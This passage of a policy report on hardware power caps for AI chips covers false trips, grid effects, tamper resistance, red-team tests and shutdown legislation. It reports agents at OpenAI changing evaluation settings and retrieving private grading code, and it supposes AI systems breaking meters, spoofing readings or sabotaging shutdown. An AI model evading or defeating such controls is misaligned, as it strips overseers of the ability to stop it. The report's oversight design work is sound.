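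Power caps and licences would still work well together, because a chip's licensed allowance resets to zero whenever it loses power. Once a power cap had switched a server off, nobody could restart its accelerators without new licences. The drawback is that an ordinary power failure would have the same effect. With 1,000 separately licensed blocks on each chip, a site with 10,000 accelerators would need 10 million new licences before it could resume work.

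Offline licensing also uses a signed allowance, but the chip does not have to stop completely when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues describe a licence as a temporary password for a fixed number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. In RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU drops to 1 percent of its performance. That is enough to diagnose a fault or fetch a new licence, but almost useless to a small user of a stolen chip. However, 100,000 accelerators at 1 percent could together match 1,000 at full speed and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 289 days. A large cluster therefore needs a complete stop, or at least a time limit on the reduced mode.

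### What a false trip costs a training run

Because the accelerators in a large training run usually wait for one another at every step, all of them have to stop if one loses power. The run then restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other data needed to continue. A false trip is equally likely at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval of work:

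accelerator-hours lost = N × (τ/2 + R)

Here N is the number of accelerators, τ is the time between checkpoints and R is the time needed to restart, both in hours. With 10,000 accelerators, hourly checkpoints and a 15-minute restart, one false trip wastes 10,000 × 0.75 = 7,500 accelerator-hours. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, that is $15,000.

A slow review can waste far more accelerator time. If the whole run waits two days for the verifier to clear one server, it loses another 480,000 accelerator-hours. If the operator can replace the server with a spare that already has a baseline, only the suspect server's eight accelerators stay idle, and the loss is 384 accelerator-hours. An operator who trains large models under a power cap should keep such spares ready.

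False trips become more serious as a run grows, because more accelerators can trip and each trip stops more of them. More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost but take time themselves. If saving takes S minutes and the run goes M minutes between false trips on average, the share of time lost is roughly

S/τ + (τ/2 + R)/M

with all times in minutes. This is smallest when τ = √(2SM). The next table assumes one false trip per accelerator every 10,000 days, one minute to save and 15 minutes to restart.

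| Accelerators in the run | Average time between false trips | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 days | 2.8 hours | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 54 minutes | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.4 hours | 17 minutes | 22% |

Part of this loss would occur without a cap, since operators also save checkpoints in case hardware fails. But a false-trip rate that would barely affect a small cluster could make a very large run impractical. A slightly wider margin would reduce the number of false trips.

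Changing the response also reduces the computing time lost. If the controller gives one minute's warning, the operator can save a checkpoint first, and the loss in the 10,000-accelerator example falls from 7,500 accelerator-hours to about 2,700. If the controller only slows the suspect accelerator for ten minutes, by as much as in the BERT test, the loss is about 130 accelerator-hours, even though the other 9,999 have to wait for the slow one.

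Inference is much less fragile, because other servers can usually take over the requests. Switching off one eight-accelerator server for 15 minutes loses only two accelerator-hours.

A warning also has a drawback when the site really has exceeded the limit, because the operator saves its undeclared work along with everything else. The checkpoint should therefore go to storage from which the operator cannot delete it, so that an inspector can examine it. If the operator's own AI system might have caused the excess, the site should also close its outside network connections during the minute of warning.

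### What a sudden cut-off does to the grid

Power stations have to match demand continuously. When a large load disappears, the generators briefly produce too much and speed up, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

In Virginia on 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line three times from each end, which produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but data centres with a combined load of about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. The grid frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage reached 7 percent above normal. NERC did not consider either level dangerous, but grid operators had to take equipment out of service to bring the voltage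 down.

Most of the loss came from a rule for counting disturbances. Many of the data centres switched to backup power after three dips within a minute and stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand. At the third dip, the grid lost about 1,260 megawatts of load, which did not return for hours.

A larger event followed in the same area on 22 July 2026, after a wire came loose from its fitting. About 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power, the most that PJM, the region's grid operator, has ever experienced. The loss of the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which then caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, according to Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, and the data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported for Reuters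 that the disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago. PJM saw no significant effect on reliability.

The computers in these events were mostly still running on backup power, but the grid would react the same way if a power cap switched them off. One site is unlikely to cause trouble on this scale, since even losing Meta's 150-megawatt data centre would be only a tenth of the 2024 loss. The danger comes from many sites stopping together, because of a regional shutdown order, a fault in shared software or licences that all expire at midnight. The 2026 event suggests that the voltage rise could then disconnect data centres unrelated to the cap.

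A verifier can avoid most of this by staggering licence expiry dates and shutting down large sites in steps. If a region's grid could absorb a loss of 100 megawatts a minute, removing 3,800 megawatts would take 38 minutes. That delay is trivial for a training run that lasts months but a much bigger problem if an AI system is attacking other computers, so the machines involved in the attack should be shut down first.

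Reconnection needs the same care, and NERC recommends that grid operators agree with large customers on how fast their load may return. US federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of 2026, and NERC and PJM sent them separate proposals in November (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first standards should require data on when such loads disconnect and how they recover, as Wharton explains. A site with a power cap would have to include the cap's behaviour in that data. Minimum requirements for staying connected through voltage disturbances are due in 2027.

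### When the monitor itself breaks

A cap can be designed to fail on, so that the machine keeps running if the meter or controller breaks. This protects honest operators from shutdowns caused by faulty equipment, but a dishonest operator or a hostile AI system could defeat the cap by damaging the monitor. A cap that fails off cuts the power instead. Petrie's security blocks and the licence-checking security module that CNAS (2024) proposed both fail off.

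If a power cap shuts off the accelerator when its meter fails, every broken meter causes a false trip. With meters that last 50 years on average, a cluster of 10,000 accelerators with one meter each will have about 200 failures a year. At 7,500 accelerator-hours per failure, the cluster would lose 1.5 million accelerator-hours a year, or 1.7 percent of its capacity.

A second meter solves most of this problem. If an accelerator's own meter fails, the controller can use the meter on the server's inlet instead. If technicians replace broken meters within a day, an accelerator somewhere in the cluster would be left without a working meter only about once in 45 years. This estimate assumes that the two meters fail independently, so they should use different hardware and software.

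If monitoring fails, a power cap should therefore cut the server's power, but only when no trusted reading remains. The server then gets one minute to save its work before the power is cut. For agreements between friendly parties that only cover total training computation, leaving the power on for a day after the failure would also be acceptable, because little undeclared training can happen in that time. Leaving it on would be a poor choice against an AI system that might deliberately break the monitor.

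The physical switch can follow the same rule. An electromagnet holds the contactor closed, and a spring opens it when the controller stops supplying current. But the controller needs its own small battery. Without one, a dip like that of the 2024 event, when the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, could release thousands of contactors at once.

A meter that gets stuck at a plausible value is more dangerous than one that stops reporting. The controller should treat a reading as missing if it never changes, lacks a current digital signature, or disagrees with the server's total. It should make these checks without using the outside network, so that a broken internet connection does not cause a shutdown.

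### A staged response and its reset rule

The following rules are one possible design for an accelerator with a baseline of 700 watts and a limit of 770. All power figures are one-minute averages unless the table gives a different averaging period.

| Stage | Trigger | Action | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Above 750 watts | Notify the operator and the verifier | Automatic below 750 watts |
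| Slow | Above 770 watts | Lower the clock until the chip draws 700 watts | Automatic after ten minutes, up to three times in 30 days |
| Stop | Still above 770 watts one minute after the order to slow down, or a fourth slowdown in 30 days | Allow one minute to save, then switch off the server | A person on site closes the switch after the verifier approves |
| Isolate | Server still drawing power ten seconds after the switch should have opened | Open the rack's supply | Inspection, repair and a new set of baseline tests |

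On today's machines, the order to slow down goes through the operator's software, so a hostile program could block it. The cap would still work, because the verifier's meter would show that the power had not fallen and the controller would move to the next stage. A chip that did not slow down would lose power about two minutes after its average draw passed the limit. If the draw rises above a fixed emergency level, such as 1,000 watts for ten seconds, the controller should skip the first two stages.

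An accelerator that stays within its cap and has one false alarm every 10,000 days would almost never be slowed four times in a month. But an operator could deliberately exceed the cap on 10,000 accelerators, using up the three automatic resets on each. The verifier should also count slowdowns across the whole site and send an inspector if the total is well above normal.

When the cause of a stop is obvious, the verifier should decide quickly. If a second meter shows that the first one read too high, the server can restart within the hour on the second meter's readings. If the power did rise, the operator has to explain the increase before the restart. The old baseline stays in force in either case, so an operator cannot get a higher limit by tripping the cap and asking for an adjustment.

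A large site should restart in steps. Restarting a tenth of a 150-megawatt data centre every five minutes would add 15 megawatts at a time and take about 45 minutes from the first step to the last. Backup batteries may draw extra power while they recharge, so the limit measured at the building's supply needs a temporary allowance, agreed in advance, but the limits on individual servers should not change.

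## Protecting and testing the monitor and the switch

A power cap is useless if someone can rewrite its limit, feed it false readings or hold its switch closed. The operator, an outsider or an AI system on the monitored machine might try any of these. Researchers have proposed hardware that would resist such interference, but the largest maker of AI chips objects that such a switch would itself become a target. The verifier also has to test that each device cuts the power when it should and not otherwise.

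### What has to be trusted

In July 2026, five AI agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). If a power limit had been stored as a setting on one of those computers, the agents could have changed it too. Every part of a cap therefore has to sit where neither the operator's software nor an AI agent with the operator's passwords can change it.

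| Part | What could go wrong if the server's software could reach it | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Software could replace a high reading with a normal one | A meter that belongs to the verifier |
| Comparison logic | An agent could stop the program or make it ignore an excess | A separate processor that runs no operator code |
| Stored baseline | An agent could raise the limit | Memory that accepts only changes signed by both parties |
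| Switch | A network command could turn the server back on | A contactor that only the controller can close |
| Reset key | Anyone who copied the key could approve a restart | A key kept off the site's network, plus a person at the switch |
| Links between the parts | Old readings or false orders could replace real ones | Sealed cables that carry signed, numbered messages |

The controller also needs a clock that only it can set. If the meter counts energy and the clock runs 10 percent fast, a chip drawing 770 watts appears to draw only 700.

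Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce evidence of which software a machine loaded. Petrie and Aarne consider this a quick way to get more reliable records, but it does not stop an operator from running different software with no checks in it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the physical platform as the first layer of security, which helps make the layers above it trustworthy, and a cap that has to stop a machine needs that physical layer.

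The controller only averages readings, compares them with a limit, checks signatures and operates a switch, so its program can be short. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, cites a US military research programme that ran from 2013 to 2017 to show that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs, by proving mathematically that the code does what it should. Such a proof is much easier for a short control program than for the software that runs a GPU. Dalrymple is less certain that anyone can secure hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks.

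### The flexible guarantee design

The most detailed proposal for protecting a monitor is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which seals a separate processor in an enclosure with the AI chip. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, this guarantee processor checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules. In the most secure version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through an interlock, which lets the guarantee processor block work that breaks a rule. The guarantee processor can also sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the model or its data.

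Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than an accelerator, its makers could publish the whole design without giving away valuable secrets. Publishing it does not prove that the chip in a particular rack matches, so Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. Another option is to run the same check on three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority. This would prevent one dishonest manufacturer from deciding the result, but more suppliers also mean more chances for sabotage.

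Most of the rules in this design depend on detailed data, such as the accelerator's memory contents, instructions and network traffic. Power readings provide a cross-check because they are hard to falsify without physically changing the equipment. If a chip's counters show that it is almost idle while a separate meter reads 650 watts, one of them must be wrong. *FLOP around and find out* describes an experiment on a machine with two NVIDIA V100s, in which a team that could not see the code estimated the number of training operations from power draw, memory traffic and traffic between the GPUs. To mislead that team, an operator would have to falsify all three kinds of readings consistently.

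Petrie and Aarne describe an existing prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements, taken by an added component that measures the accelerator from outside. They give no sampling rate, accuracy or test results. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build an open-source proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of which would pay for the AI processor. They meant it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne do not say whether their prototype is the same device. Measuring power is the easier part of a power cap, and the prototype does not show that a switch would withstand an attack.

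The enclosure is difficult to build around an accelerator because it has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip and allow technicians to replace parts that fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip, but it would contain more parts that can fail, and an attacker who got through it would reach every accelerator inside.

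A power cap could avoid much of this difficulty by sealing only the meter, the controller, the switch and the supply connections. Technicians could then cool and repair the accelerators as usual. Petrie and colleagues list a similar bolt-on power monitor as an alternative to their main design. They preferred the main design because its access to memory and communications allows more detailed rules, but a power cap does not need those rules.

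The smaller device could also be ready sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new accelerators with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace unprotected chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data centres would take two to ten person-years of work, with results within one to three years.

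### Companies, criminal groups and states

How much protection a device needs depends on who physically controls it and whether inspectors can visit. The comparison below combines Ansari's three classes of attacker with Petrie and Aarne's estimates of how many people each class could use.

| | Company | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and tools | Usually a few trusted employees | Commercially available laboratory tools, used on selected devices | Hundreds of specialists in secret, or thousands in an open breach |
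| Main danger | Software flaws and loopholes in the rules | Stolen or smuggled chips that no inspector will see | Weaknesses hidden in the design or added during manufacture |
| Most useful protection | Signed firmware, seals, surprise inspections and fines | Chips that stop working without permission or when someone opens them | Joint supervision of manufacture, random examination of devices and intelligence work |

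A company that tampers with its machines has reason to involve few people, because any of them might report it. Petrie and Aarne point out that dozens of Volkswagen employees nevertheless helped modify cars to pass emissions tests. An inspector should therefore not rule out a company organising tampering across many machines.

A power cap does little against a criminal group that steals accelerators, because the thieves can leave the meter and the switch behind. Only protection built into the chip, such as an embedded off-switch, stays with a stolen chip, and current chips have little such protection. Ansari cites a RAND report which found that the H100's security features suit cloud customers who share a machine but do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

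A state may help design or manufacture the device meant to monitor it, and could introduce a subtle weakness before the device is first sealed. It could also change its mind about the agreement and attack its devices openly, no longer needing to avoid detection. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of the same study, expect flexible guarantees to have their most distinctive advantages in international governance, where they would also face the strongest opponents.

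### Detecting interference or preventing it

Ansari prefers tamper evidence to tamper-proofing because protection only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminal groups, and ensure that cheating by a state leaves traces inspectors can find. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break even the best of today's enclosures, which supports this more modest aim, but nobody outside government knows what it would cost per device.

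Tamper evidence works best when the cheating has to be widespread. Suppose a state interferes with 100 of 10,000 devices, and inspectors examine 300 at random. If they always recognise tampering, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered device. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance is still 78 percent. If only ten devices are altered and inspectors always recognise tampering, the chance falls to 26 percent, but ten accelerators add very little to a large training run. Random sampling does not suit a single meter or switch that controls a whole building, so inspectors would have to examine it on every visit.

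Tamper evidence also has serious limits. It does not deter a thief whom nobody will inspect or a state that no longer cares about being caught. It also misses a weakness added at the factory, which leaves every seal intact. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated, which is why Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several kinds with continuous video. Even a perfect seal reveals interference only at the next inspection, which may be too late because an AI system might need only an hour to act.

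The alternative is a tamper response, in which the device disables itself when its sensors detect someone opening the enclosure. Some designs permanently destroy the accelerator. With these designs, if each of 10,000 devices had one false alarm every thousand years, the site would lose ten accelerators a year, or $300,000 worth at $30,000 each. Petrie and colleagues also require that the design prevent an attacker from using the response to disable many chips at once.

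A power cap can use a milder response than permanent disablement. When the enclosure detects an intrusion, it can open the switch and erase the controller's keys, so that the server stays off until an inspector replaces the controller. A false alarm then requires a visit from an inspector but doesn't destroy an accelerator. The milder response seems better for a data centre, where the attacker has to get a whole server running again, while permanent disablement makes more sense for chips that might be stolen.

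### The objection to kill switches

NVIDIA opposes any built-in control that could disable its chips remotely. In the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, chief security officer David Reber Jr. argued that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Law's *NVIDIA* reported the statement in August 2025. China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*.

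Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and Reber argues that the government's access alone was enough to undermine users' trust.

NVIDIA has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its objection is serious regardless. If one key controlled a national system of remote switches, a thief who stole it could stop every AI data centre in the country and suddenly remove a large load from the electricity grid. The legitimate key-holder could also misuse it. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject a system that gives one exporting country such leverage over them, and he cites warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse controls on computing. O'Gara and colleagues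 add that badly designed monitoring hardware could help governments spy on their citizens.

A power cap can meet part of this objection by acting locally. Its controller opens the switch when its own meter shows an excess, so the device need not accept remote shutdown commands. Petrie and colleagues designed a similar system, which can work without a network connection and sends out only information that the owner has had a chance to review. Dalrymple would also forbid any secret way to shut down an owner's work and would allow restrictions only under published policies.

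Even if the switch acts locally, someone outside the site still has to approve restarts and new baselines. A key-holder who could lower the limit to 100 watts could use that ability as a kill switch. The parties could prevent this by storing in each device a minimum limit that no update could go below. If they had agreed to reduce the site's power over time, the minimum would have to fall on the same schedule. Petrie and Aarne discuss comparable fallback rules that nobody could revoke, but warn that a security flaw in those rules would be impossible to repair without the owner's cooperation.

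Protecting against misuse also conflicts with responding quickly in an emergency. Dalrymple suggests that devices might accept new policies as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. But an attacker would want to capture a channel that can change the rules on every chip within ten minutes. A power cap that needs a new baseline a few times a year does not need such a channel, because an inspector can bring the update to the site.

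Dividing the key among several holders reduces the danger from theft and from abuse by any one of them. Suppose each of five holders has an independent 5 percent chance of having its key stolen in a given year. If any approval needs three signatures, the chance that thieves collect enough keys is about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key. Requiring all five signatures would lower that chance further. But if each holder also had a 5 percent chance of being unreachable when a site needed to restart, the restart would stall 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.12 percent under the three-signature rule.

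These figures depend on the key-holders being independent. If all five used the same security product, one flaw could expose every key, and a group of allied governments might agree to misuse their keys. The operator's country should therefore hold enough keys to block any change it has not accepted. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a smaller majority to adjust a number within an agreed range than to replace the whole program. Ansari rates a related idea, shared control over the start of training runs, as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and its supporters have not settled what should happen when a key-holder fails to respond.

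Open designs address Reber's complaint about secrecy, because the owner can check for hidden commands before installing the device. Current practice in physical security is less open. As of April 2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest US government rating for protecting cryptographic hardware, and neither company published much about how the protection works. A verifier may therefore have to accept a controller with fully public code inside an enclosure with partly secret sensors. That would be tolerable if the secret part could only cut the power, and could not restore it or change a reading.

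Together, these measures address the objection about a hidden backdoor fairly well. They do less to address the one about concentrated power, because whoever approves restarts can still keep a site closed by refusing to sign. Review deadlines and a right of appeal would have to limit that power, since hardware cannot detect an unfair refusal.

### An acceptance test

A verifier should test the complete device in the rack, because parts that work separately may fail together. The test below uses the accelerator with a 700-watt baseline and a 770-watt limit, and the staged response described earlier. The verifier should first check that the device detects an obvious excess, since there is little point in paying experts to attack one that doesn't.

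| Step | What the testers do | The device fails if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known excess | Use a calibrated load to raise the draw from 700 to 790, 850 and 1,000 watts | The power stays on past the deadline, even once |
| 2. Legitimate peaks | Run the heaviest approved programs at the highest permitted temperature | False trips exceed the agreed rate |
| 3. Lost sensor or power | Disconnect or freeze each meter, cut the network and imitate brief voltage dips | The server keeps running with no trusted reading, or a brief dip opens the switch |
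| 4. Restart | Restore the power with missing, expired and reused approvals, then with valid ones | The server starts without valid approval, stays off with it, or returns with a different limit |
| 5. Red team | Pay independent experts to attack the device | They defeat it within the limits agreed for that class of attacker |
| 6. Updates | Repeat steps 1 to 4 after each change, and step 5 after major ones | Any earlier result gets worse, or the installed code differs from the approved version |

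In the first step, the extra load should come from test equipment that does not respond to commands to slow down, to show whether the cap still works when the server's software does not carry them out. After a jump from 700 to 790 watts, the one-minute average passes 770 after about 47 seconds. The slowing and saving stages take another two minutes, so the power should go off within three minutes of the jump. At 1,000 watts, the emergency rule should cut the power after about 70 seconds. A meter that reads 2 percent low would still show the 790-watt load as 774 watts, which is above 770, so ordinary measurement error would not explain a failure to cut the power.

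Electricity companies have already tested whether AI data centres can change their power draw on command. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a London trial that met all of its more than 200 power targets and cut power by 30 percent in under 40 seconds. EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), written with companies including the grid operator National Grid, describes sites whose software makes such changes automatically. The trial is a useful model for issuing and recording test commands, but its operator took part willingly, whereas a power cap has to pass its tests even when the operator's software does nothing or works against it.

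Two hundred consecutive successes are also limited evidence of reliability. If the tests are independent, a device that fails 1.5 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 200. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 consecutive successes, and the testers should spread those tests over many devices.

False trips are much rarer, so the second step takes longer. To show with the same confidence that an accelerator has no more than one false trip every 10,000 days, the testers need about 30,000 accelerator-days without a false trip. A thousand accelerators would provide that many in a month, but a single server tested for a week would provide far too few. If one false trip occurred, the testers would have to continue to about 47,000 accelerator-days.

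In the third step, testers can reproduce the voltage dips of the 2024 disturbance in Virginia, and the switch should stay closed throughout. The controller should also follow the rules given earlier for failed meters and lost network connections. The fourth step should also check that a power failure does not erase the controller's count of earlier slowdowns. Otherwise, an operator could clear the count by switching off the supply.

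Petrie and Aarne recommend having outside red teams test both the enclosure and the complete system. For a power cap, the team should receive the published design, several sample devices and the operator's administrator passwords. It should include capable AI agents with the same passwords, because the cap has to resist attacks from them too. A device should fail the test for every use if software alone can change a reading, raise the limit or close the switch.

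The standard for physical attacks depends on the device's purpose. A device for a treaty with regular inspections can pass if the experts get in but always leave visible damage. A device for a site that inspectors cannot visit should fail if the experts get in at all. The red team should also try to shut servers down without permission, since that is the danger NVIDIA describes. The device fails if one stolen key or false signal can switch off many servers, even if nobody can use the same flaw to exceed the power limit. The team should report its methods privately and publish the result only after the maker repairs the flaw.

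Updates are risky because one mistake can reach every device at once. The verifier should install a new version on perhaps 1 percent of the devices, repeat the tests there and wait before updating the rest. Controllers should block a return to any older version with a known flaw. Between updates, inspectors can repeat the excess-load test on a few servers at unannounced times, after moving their work elsewhere. If a device that passed at installation fails to detect the excess load, inspectors should test every device with the same hardware and code before trusting any of them again.

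## Writing the cap into a law or treaty

A device that passes every test still has no legal force until a law or treaty requires operators to install it and sets out what happens when it cuts the power. Recent proposals in the United States and Britain would let officials order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres, and Texas already requires equipment that can disconnect some large electricity users. None of these measures limits how much power AI computation may draw, so a legislature that wanted a cap would have to write most of the terms itself.

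### What the text has to fix

A domestic law could settle the main terms like this:

| Term | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Covered hardware | Every accelerator whose owner has enough of them to draw more than 1 megawatt in total |
| Limit and unit | Watts averaged over one minute and kilowatt-hours per day, both measured at the server's power inlet |
| Margin | 10 percent above the baseline in any minute, and 2 percent above what the declared work should need in any day |
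| Baseline | The verifier measures it with the operator present, and both sign the record |
| Restart | Three of five key-holders approve, and a person on site closes the switch |
| Appeal | An independent engineer decides within 24 hours, and a court can review the decision later |
| False trips | The verifier pays a fixed sum for each lost accelerator-hour if its equipment was at fault |
| Changes to the limit | A yearly review, with published reasons and six months' notice |

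An owner just below the 1-megawatt cut-off could run about 1,400 H100s, which would take about 200 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Counting all of an owner's sites together stops a company from escaping the law by building many small ones. The text can probably exempt gaming computers, since Aarne and Petrie expect that even an international agreement could exempt consumer graphics cards.

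The law or treaty needs to specify a numerical limit, where to measure power and how long to average it over, because a training chip's power can briefly exceed the limit even when its one-minute average stays below it.

The offences should be acts that an inspector can prove, such as bypassing a meter, breaking a seal or refusing entry. A cut-off alone should not count as an offence, because the meter cannot show why the power rose.

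Liability for false trips affects how both sides behave. With one false trip a day, the 10,000-accelerator training run described earlier would lose about $5.5 million of computing time a year, or 3 percent of its value. If the operator always bears that loss, the verifier has little reason to buy better meters. If the verifier always pays the full rental price, it will prefer a margin so wide that the cap rarely takes effect, and an operator with idle machines might provoke false trips to collect the payment. Having the verifier pay a fixed amount slightly below the rental price reduces both problems. The law should also protect operators from claims by customers who lose service in a lawful cut-off, and require backup capacity for users such as hospitals.

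The limit has to change because a fixed number of watts allows more capable AI every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends a panel of experts who regularly revise the limit on computation, and regulators who can adopt the new figure quickly. The European Commission can already update the EU threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament. The panel would choose the figure using a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched an earlier one's score with half the computation, for example, the panel might halve the limit, with a safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Companies would have to disclose how much computation their models took, which they may resist.

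### Proposals for shutdown orders

US Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The text he published would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At $2 per accelerator-hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours on H100s, enough for about 7×10^25 operations. The same sum will buy more operations as cloud computing gets cheaper, although the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year.

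These companies would have to remain able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then verify. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, enough to rent more than 400,000 accelerators at the same price.

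A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a missed deadline would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. These rules suit an emergency, but a power cap's routine trips need the opposite default. Ten thousand idle accelerators cost $480,000 a day, and a restart under the old limit is fairly safe because the cap still works. If an appeal is not decided by the deadline, the key-holders should have to approve a restart, unless inspectors have found signs of tampering or of an AI system acting against its operators.

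Under another rule in the bill, a company that fixes a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not broken the law. This rule would be dangerous for a power cap, because a site with 100,000 accelerators and a broken cap could perform about 10^26 undeclared operations in that time.

The bill contains one possible legal basis for a cap. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring graduated responses, including a reduction in the computing power available to an AI system. A power limit could achieve that reduction. But these responses would apply only when there was evidence of a credible risk, whereas a cap applies all the time.

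The bill has not become law. PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists no roll-call votes on it. The site lists supporters from both parties, the latest of whom joined on 5 October 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

The British proposal would apply to whole data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted *Amendment NC12* (2026) to the UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The amendment would let the government give a minister the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

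Data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment they needed to obey such an order and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, they would have to report what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. If officials suspected an operator of breaking these rules, they could turn off its systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation, a remedy that the American bill lacks.

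The House of Commons passed the bill on 16 June 2026, apparently without the amendment. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). On 19 October it put forward its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them. The bill was still before Parliament on 16 November, with a major vote due eight days later, according to Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026).

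Both proposals focus on AI systems that people outside the company already use, so they might not cover a model that escaped control during training. A power cap would apply to the machines whether or not anyone had released the model.

### Disconnecting large loads in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* took effect on 20 June 2025, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). It is meant to keep the electricity grid reliable. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, expects demand to grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 gigawatts in 2024, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025).

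The law covers customers that connect to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. Before connecting a customer, the utility must arrange a way to reduce that customer's load during electricity shortages, and any necessary equipment must already be in place. Critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities are exempt. Utility Dive puts the threshold at 75 megawatts. The clause about this equipment gives no figure, but the law uses 75 megawatts in other rules on large customers. That threshold would be too high for an AI cap because it could leave out a site with tens of thousands of H100s.

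The Texas law limits the power a site takes from the grid. In an emergency, customers whose own generators can supply at least half of their demand may have to either start those generators or reduce their load. A data centre that starts its generators can continue training, so disconnecting it from the grid would not enforce an AI cap.

A legislature could still copy the requirement that sites install equipment before they are connected. A company waiting for electricity has a strong reason to cooperate, and technicians can fit and test the switches before any customer depends on the site. But the rule would not cover sites that connected earlier.

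| Measure | What triggers it | Who acts | What stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bill | An official finds that a serious incident has occurred | The company, on orders | An AI system or access to it | Pending, no roll-call vote |
| UK amendment | A minister believes there is an AI emergency | The operator, or officials if it disobeys | A data centre or AI system | Government rejected the idea |
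| Texas law | A shortage of electricity | The utility | Supply from the grid | In force |
| Standing power cap | A reading above the agreed limit | A controller on site | The server | Proposal only |

A shutdown order can take effect only after an official learns of an incident, understands it and reaches the company. A standing cap can act within minutes because the parties have already agreed on the limit, so the operator has to raise any objections earlier, when the verifier sets the baseline. A country would probably want both, because an order can stop a dangerous model that draws too little power to trigger the cap. The country should send shutdown orders to people at the site, so that the cap's controller never has to accept a remote command to cut the power.

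### How an agreement between states differs

A national regulator can fine a company, take it to court or refuse it an electricity connection, and it can change the rules if the cap is badly designed. A state that signs a treaty has no regulator above it, so the treaty has to specify who may enter a site, what counts as a breach and how the other parties may respond.

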